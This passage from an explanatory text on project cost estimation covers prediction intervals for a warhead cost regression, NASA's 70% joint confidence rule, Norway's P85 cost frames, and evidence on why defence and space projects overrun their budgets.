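The Forest Service requests fire money every year and can correct the previous year's mistake, but a government usually commits to a missile or spacecraft once, years before it knows the final cost. Defence and space agencies nevertheless estimate these costs in much the same way as the department, often from about as few data points.

### From a cost equation to a budget

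The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* shows the method on its invented missile program. The cost-estimating relationship for the warhead comes from ten earlier systems, with warheads weighing 6 to 31 pounds and costing $31,000 to $67,000 for the first unit. In thousands of dollars, the fitted line is

Cost = 30.15 + 1.049 × warhead weight.

The residual standard deviation is 5.126. For a new 25-pound warhead, the point forecast is 56.36 and the leverage is 0.174, so the 90% upper limit is

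56.36 + 1.397 × 5.126 × √1.174 = 64.12.

In one place the handbook calls the range from $48,000 to $64,000 a 90% interval, but by its own calculation this is the 80% interval, whose upper end is the 90% limit.

To get from one equation to a budget for the whole program, the analyst:

1. fits an equation for each part that has enough past data, and calculates its prediction interval;
2. gives each uncertain input, such as weight, a distribution of its own;
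3. makes staff costs depend on the length of the project, so that a delay raises the cost;
4. adds specific events from the program's list of risks, each with a probability and a cost;
5. simulates all of these together thousands of times, allowing for correlation, and reads the chosen level from the distribution of total cost.

When an input is more likely to grow than to shrink, the analyst has to correct the forecast as well as widen the interval. Suppose the engineers think the warhead will most likely weigh 25 pounds but could weigh anything from 23 to 33. With a triangular distribution, a common choice for inputs, the average weight is 27 pounds. The average forecast rises to $58,500 and the 90% limit rises by $2,900 to about $67,000. Only about $800 of the increase in the limit comes from the extra spread, and the rest comes from the higher average weight.

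Some correlation arises because the cost of one part depends on the cost of another. The handbook estimates training as a fraction of the missile's cost, so a simulation run with an expensive missile also has expensive training.

Cost analysts usually prefer errors proportional to cost, since a constant error is too large for cheap items and too small for expensive ones. The handbook also cites about 1,400 distributions fitted to cost data, in which the right-skewed lognormal was most often the best fit and the normal rarely was. But its rule of thumb, like Book's, calls for proportional errors when costs vary by more than a factor of ten. The costs of the ten warheads vary by little more than a factor of two, so the simple formula is adequate for them.

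Analysts often have a regression equation without the data behind it. In that case, the handbook has them multiply the standard error by a factor that depends on the sample size and on how different the new system is, or by 1.20 if they know neither. For the warhead, the handbook uses a factor of 1.267 with the normal multiplier and gets a 90% limit of $64,690, slightly above the exact $64,120. The exact factor for this warhead's weight is only 1.083, but the larger factor happens to make up for using the normal multiplier instead of the t quantile. With the exact factor and the normal multiplier, the limit would be about $63,500, which is too low.

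### Agency rules on budget levels

NASA has the most detailed rule, set out in *NPR 7120.5F*, its manual for managing space projects. When a project with an expected lifetime cost above $250 million moves from preliminary design to final design and construction, NASA has to budget it at a 70% joint confidence level, meaning a 70% probability that the project meets both its cost target and its completion date. Projects of $1 billion or more have to meet the same standard one phase earlier. A senior official can approve a lower level but has to justify it in writing.

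NASA's rule is stricter than a P70 cost budget because its 70% level applies to cost and schedule together, so each one alone needs a higher level. If cost and schedule were independent and had equal levels, each would need about 84%, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. With a correlation of 0.5, each would need about 81%.

The interim edition containing this text was due to expire in December 2025, but GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, still names NPR 7120.5F as the governing policy. Prince's *Programmatic Risk Analysis and the JCL* (2018) reports that the US Energy Department had also begun to use joint confidence levels for highly complex projects and those with firm completion dates.

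US defence programs have no comparable fixed level. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 required officials to justify any confidence level below 80%. Congress later removed that threshold, and the law now calls for a discussion of risk and its possible effects on cost. Officials still have to choose a confidence level, though the joint handbook explains how to calculate one.

Norway has used two budget levels for its largest state projects since 2000. Outside consultants review the cost estimate before parliament votes on the project. Parliament normally approves a cost frame near P85, while the agency that builds the project works to a target near P50, and the ministry controls the difference.

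Norway's rule would give the department a target of 220 and a cost frame of 227.0. By the cost-ratio rule, a P85 frame is right when a dollar of overrun does 5.7 times as much harm as an unused dollar.

### How the limits have held up

*Parametric Joint Confidence Level Analysis* (Jardine, Smart and Roye, 2021) reproduces a table of ten past projects from Christian Smart's 2020 book on project risk. The actual cost exceeded the estimated 90% level in eight of them. In five it was at least 1.5 times that level, and in two of those it was at least double. Two of the ten projects were cancelled, and their costs would otherwise have grown further.

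If the limits had been sound and the projects independent, the chance of eight or more overruns in ten would have been less than one in two million. The overruns were also too large to be ordinary scatter around a correct model. An equivalent overrun for the department would be a cost of $343,000 next year, 19 standard errors above the forecast.

The ten projects are not a random sample, however, so their failure rate of eight in ten isn't an estimate of how often 90% limits fail in general. The projects' estimates also came from several methods. At least two projects had a joint analysis of cost and schedule, and Smart or one of his co-authors estimated another from regressions on past missions. The table can't show which method caused the failures.

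Jardine and colleagues also report that about one in six defence and NASA missions costs at least twice as much as initially planned. On that record, a budget would have needed to be about double the initial plan to have a five-in-six chance of being enough.

Overruns have been less severe at NASA, according to GAO's reviews. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that most of the major projects completed since 2009 had avoided significant overruns. Three of the 53 projects in its analysis accounted for almost half of the total overruns. In the 2026 review, the 18 projects in development had together exceeded their original development budgets by $4.7 billion, or 16%. The Orion crew capsule accounted for 73% of that excess, and the other 17 projects were together about 6% over budget.

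Most of the 18 projects are unfinished, and their reported costs are still those in their original budgets, so they don't test the 70% rule. Four finished between July 2025 and April 2026. The space probe IMAP cost 4% less than its original development budget. The other three exceeded theirs by 47% (the radar satellite NISAR), 51% (Orion) and 64% (an experimental quiet supersonic aircraft). If each budget had at least a 70% chance of being enough and the projects were independent, the chance of three or more overruns in four would be at most about 8%. This suggests that budgets set under the rule are enough less often than intended, but four projects are a very small sample, and NASA may have approved a lower level for some of them.

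A second comparison uses the projects that NASA has already had to re-budget. NASA normally sets a new baseline when a project's estimated development cost has grown by 30% or more, and must calculate a new joint confidence level when it does so. The figures below are lifetime costs in millions of dollars, from GAO.

| Project | Original budget | Revised budget | Latest cost | Excess over revised budget |
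| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet supersonic aircraft | 582 | 839 | 902 | 7.6% |
| NISAR | 867 | 1,118 | 1,174 | 5.0% |
| Orion | 11,284 | 13,811 | 14,756 | 6.8% |
| Solar electric propulsion | 336 | 382 | 402 | 5.2% |

All four exceeded their second budget too, although the managers knew far more by then and had less work left. The aircraft project has since reported a lower cost that NASA hasn't finalised. These projects were already in trouble, so they are weak evidence about a typical project, but they suggest that the revised estimates were still too low.

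Norwegian projects have done better. In *Cost Overruns in Road Construction*, Odeck (2004) studied 620 Norwegian road projects from 1992 to 1995 and found an average overrun of 7.9%, with results for individual projects ranging from 59% below the estimate to 183% above it. These overruns were measured against a single estimate, before the P85 rule was introduced. Follow-up work on the early projects under the rule found that about four in five finished within the cost frame, close to the 85% expected with a P85 limit.

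The Norwegian record shows that upper limits for large projects can be roughly right, but the contrast with Smart's table doesn't prove that Norway's rule works better than NASA's. Engineers have built many similar roads, while a spacecraft is often the first of its kind. Norway also sets the cost frame late in planning, after some of the cost growth has happened.

### Why costs exceed the limits

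The simplest explanation is that the models leave out risks. The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* advises analysts to usually exclude natural disasters, supplier bankruptcies and world events. It treats inflation, changing requirements and cuts by Congress as optional, because analysts have no standard method for them. Leaving out such risks may be reasonable when comparing designs, but a budget has to cover whatever happens. If a project has a 20% chance of some excluded event that would break the budget, a P80 budget has only a 64% chance of being enough.

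Some of NASA's recent overruns involved events of this kind. A failure on a separate Indian mission held up NISAR's launch until engineers had checked that the same fault wouldn't affect its rocket. Orion's latest delay, of seven months, cost $261 million, or about $37 million a month. Staff still have to be paid while a project is late, so almost any outside event that causes a delay also raises the cost.

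A change of scope is a different problem, because the agency bought something other than what the estimate covered. For example, the thruster contract and requirements changed during the solar electric propulsion project. The cost of an added feature should not count as a forecasting error, but in practice it is hard to tell an added feature from work that the original plan should have included, and the budget runs short in both cases.

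Optimism is the third explanation. Prince argues that people are overconfident, and that their preconceived ideas determine what data they look for and what they see in it. Overconfidence matters most when experts use their judgement to set the ranges, as they often do for small parts of a new system. The business students in the scenario experiment were overconfident too, and nearly always understated how much demand varied.

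Political pressure would have a similar effect on the estimates. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and the people who made it may have left by the time the final cost is known. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects in several countries. Costs exceeded the estimates in almost nine out of ten projects, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. The estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. The researchers concluded that strategic misrepresentation explained this better than honest error, because honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes.

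Selection weakens that inference, because it can produce the same pattern without any dishonesty. Suppose a government compares ten proposals that will all turn out to cost the same. Each has an honest, unbiased forecast and a correct 90% upper limit, with the same margin between forecast and limit, and the forecast errors are independent. If the government picks the project with the lowest forecast, the cost will exceed that project's limit about 65% of the time, because the probability that at least one of the ten limits is too low is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. Real proposals differ in cost and value, so the effect is usually smaller, but competition for approval always favours projects with accidentally low estimates.

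The overruns alone can't show how much each explanation contributes. Omitted risks are the best-documented cause of the NASA overruns, since GAO describes specific events, but those events don't easily explain why forecasters keep leaving such risks out. Agencies have long known that launches slip and requirements change, so an estimate that leaves no room for this probably also reflects optimism or pressure.

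### Regressions on whole past projects

Jardine and colleagues recommend estimating the cost of a project as a whole from the final costs of earlier projects. The usual alternative is to build the estimate up from a detailed schedule, with a separate range for each task. This takes more work, can only include the problems that someone thinks of, and requires ranges for small tasks, for which there is little data.

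A regression on whole projects doesn't need a list of possible problems, because the final costs of past projects include the consequences of any launch delays, failed tests and funding cuts. Some of these costs shift the fitted line upward, and the differences between lucky and unlucky projects appear in the residuals. The prediction interval is then wide enough to cover the usual surprises, even though nobody can say which ones will occur. Jardine and colleagues compare this to insurance, where an actuary can price a risk without knowing who will have an accident.

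They get a joint confidence level by fitting one model for cost and another for duration, then combining the two in a joint distribution with a correlation. Duration is harder to predict. In their software example, the cost equation had an R² of 0.74, but no regression for duration was statistically significant. They instead used a regression tree, which had an R² of 0.50. The tree splits past projects into groups by features such as the development process and predicts a new project's duration from its group.

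Their best evidence is one of Smart's ten projects, which finished on time and at a cost within 1% of the 50% level estimated this way. But this is a single success, reported by the analysts who favour the method. The 50% estimate may have been close by luck, and one project can't show whether the 90% level was right.

The method also has several limits of its own:

- **Cancelled projects drop out of the data.** They have no final cost, and many were cancelled because they were becoming too expensive. A regression on completed projects is therefore likely to be too optimistic.
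- **Analysts may clean out the surprises.** If they adjust past costs to remove changes of scope or unusual delays, the residuals no longer include them.
- **Inputs grow.** The equations usually rely on the final weight of past systems, while the planner of a new one has only an early estimate. As with the department's workload, the cleanest repair is to fit the line to the weights that engineers expected at the same stage of earlier projects.
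- **New systems may lie outside the data.** The interval widens with leverage, but not for the possibility that a new technology follows a different line.

The detailed method has its own version of most of these limitations, so they aren't a reason to prefer it, but a planner should compare the two methods because of them. If the detailed estimate has a much narrower range than past projects justify, it probably leaves something out.

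A realistic range for a new kind of project can be very wide. Suppose a regression on the logarithm of cost has a forecast standard error of 0.5. The P70 budget is then 1.3 times the median, the P80 budget 1.5 times and the P90 budget 1.9 times. By contrast, the department's P90 budget is only 4% above its forecast. An agency that can barely afford its projects at the median can't budget all of them at P90, so choosing a higher level means starting fewer projects.

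### When a generous budget gets spent

The main objection to a high budget level, which Bitten and Hunt raised, is that managers spend whatever they are given, so a higher budget raises the cost of the project.

There is good evidence that government offices spend money they would otherwise lose. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies' contract spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. The information technology projects they bought that week also had lower quality ratings. This evidence is about expiring annual budgets, though, and doesn't show how much a larger reserve would add to the cost of a spacecraft.

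A small example is NASA's IMAP mission, which launched three months early with $22.2 million of its development reserves unspent. The project moved that money into its operations phase, where a little over half covered cost increases from inflation and higher rates, and the rest went into reserves. The money stayed with IMAP instead of going to a project that was running short, though this was not necessarily wasteful.

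IMAP was the only one of the 18 projects in GAO's 2026 review that was below its original development budget. Underruns should be rare if managers tend to spend whatever they have, but they would also be rare if the original budgets were too low, and most of the other projects have not finished yet. The NASA figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

The cost-ratio rule can account for this behaviour. In the earlier example, a dollar of overrun cost the department $1.80, and an unused dollar cost only $0.20 because it came back at the end of the year. Suppose the manager instead spends every spare dollar on extras worth 50 cents. The organisation could have used that dollar for other work worth $1.20, so b rises to the difference, $0.70. The best level falls from 90% to 1.80/2.50, or 72%, and the budget falls from 228.9 to about 223.9. The objection is a reason to lower the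 upper limit, but not, in this case, to budget at the point forecast.

The usual response is to split the target, as NASA and Norway do, so that a higher authority holds part of the budget. NASA calls the manager's share the management agreement and the full amount the agency baseline commitment. It can't fund the manager below the 50% joint confidence level without written justification. For the department, a split at P50 and P90 would give the manager 220 and leave 8.9 with head office.

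As with any central reserve, headquarters must be able to refuse requests but also pay quickly, since each month of delay can cost millions. With sound forecasts, about half of all managers will need some of the reserve, so asking for it shouldn't count as a failure. Bitten and Hunt's simulation supported holding money back in this way, but they didn't compare real projects with and without a split.

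Splitting the target also can't make up for an upper limit that is too low. NISAR, Orion and the supersonic aircraft each cost more than their whole original baseline, including any reserve that headquarters held.
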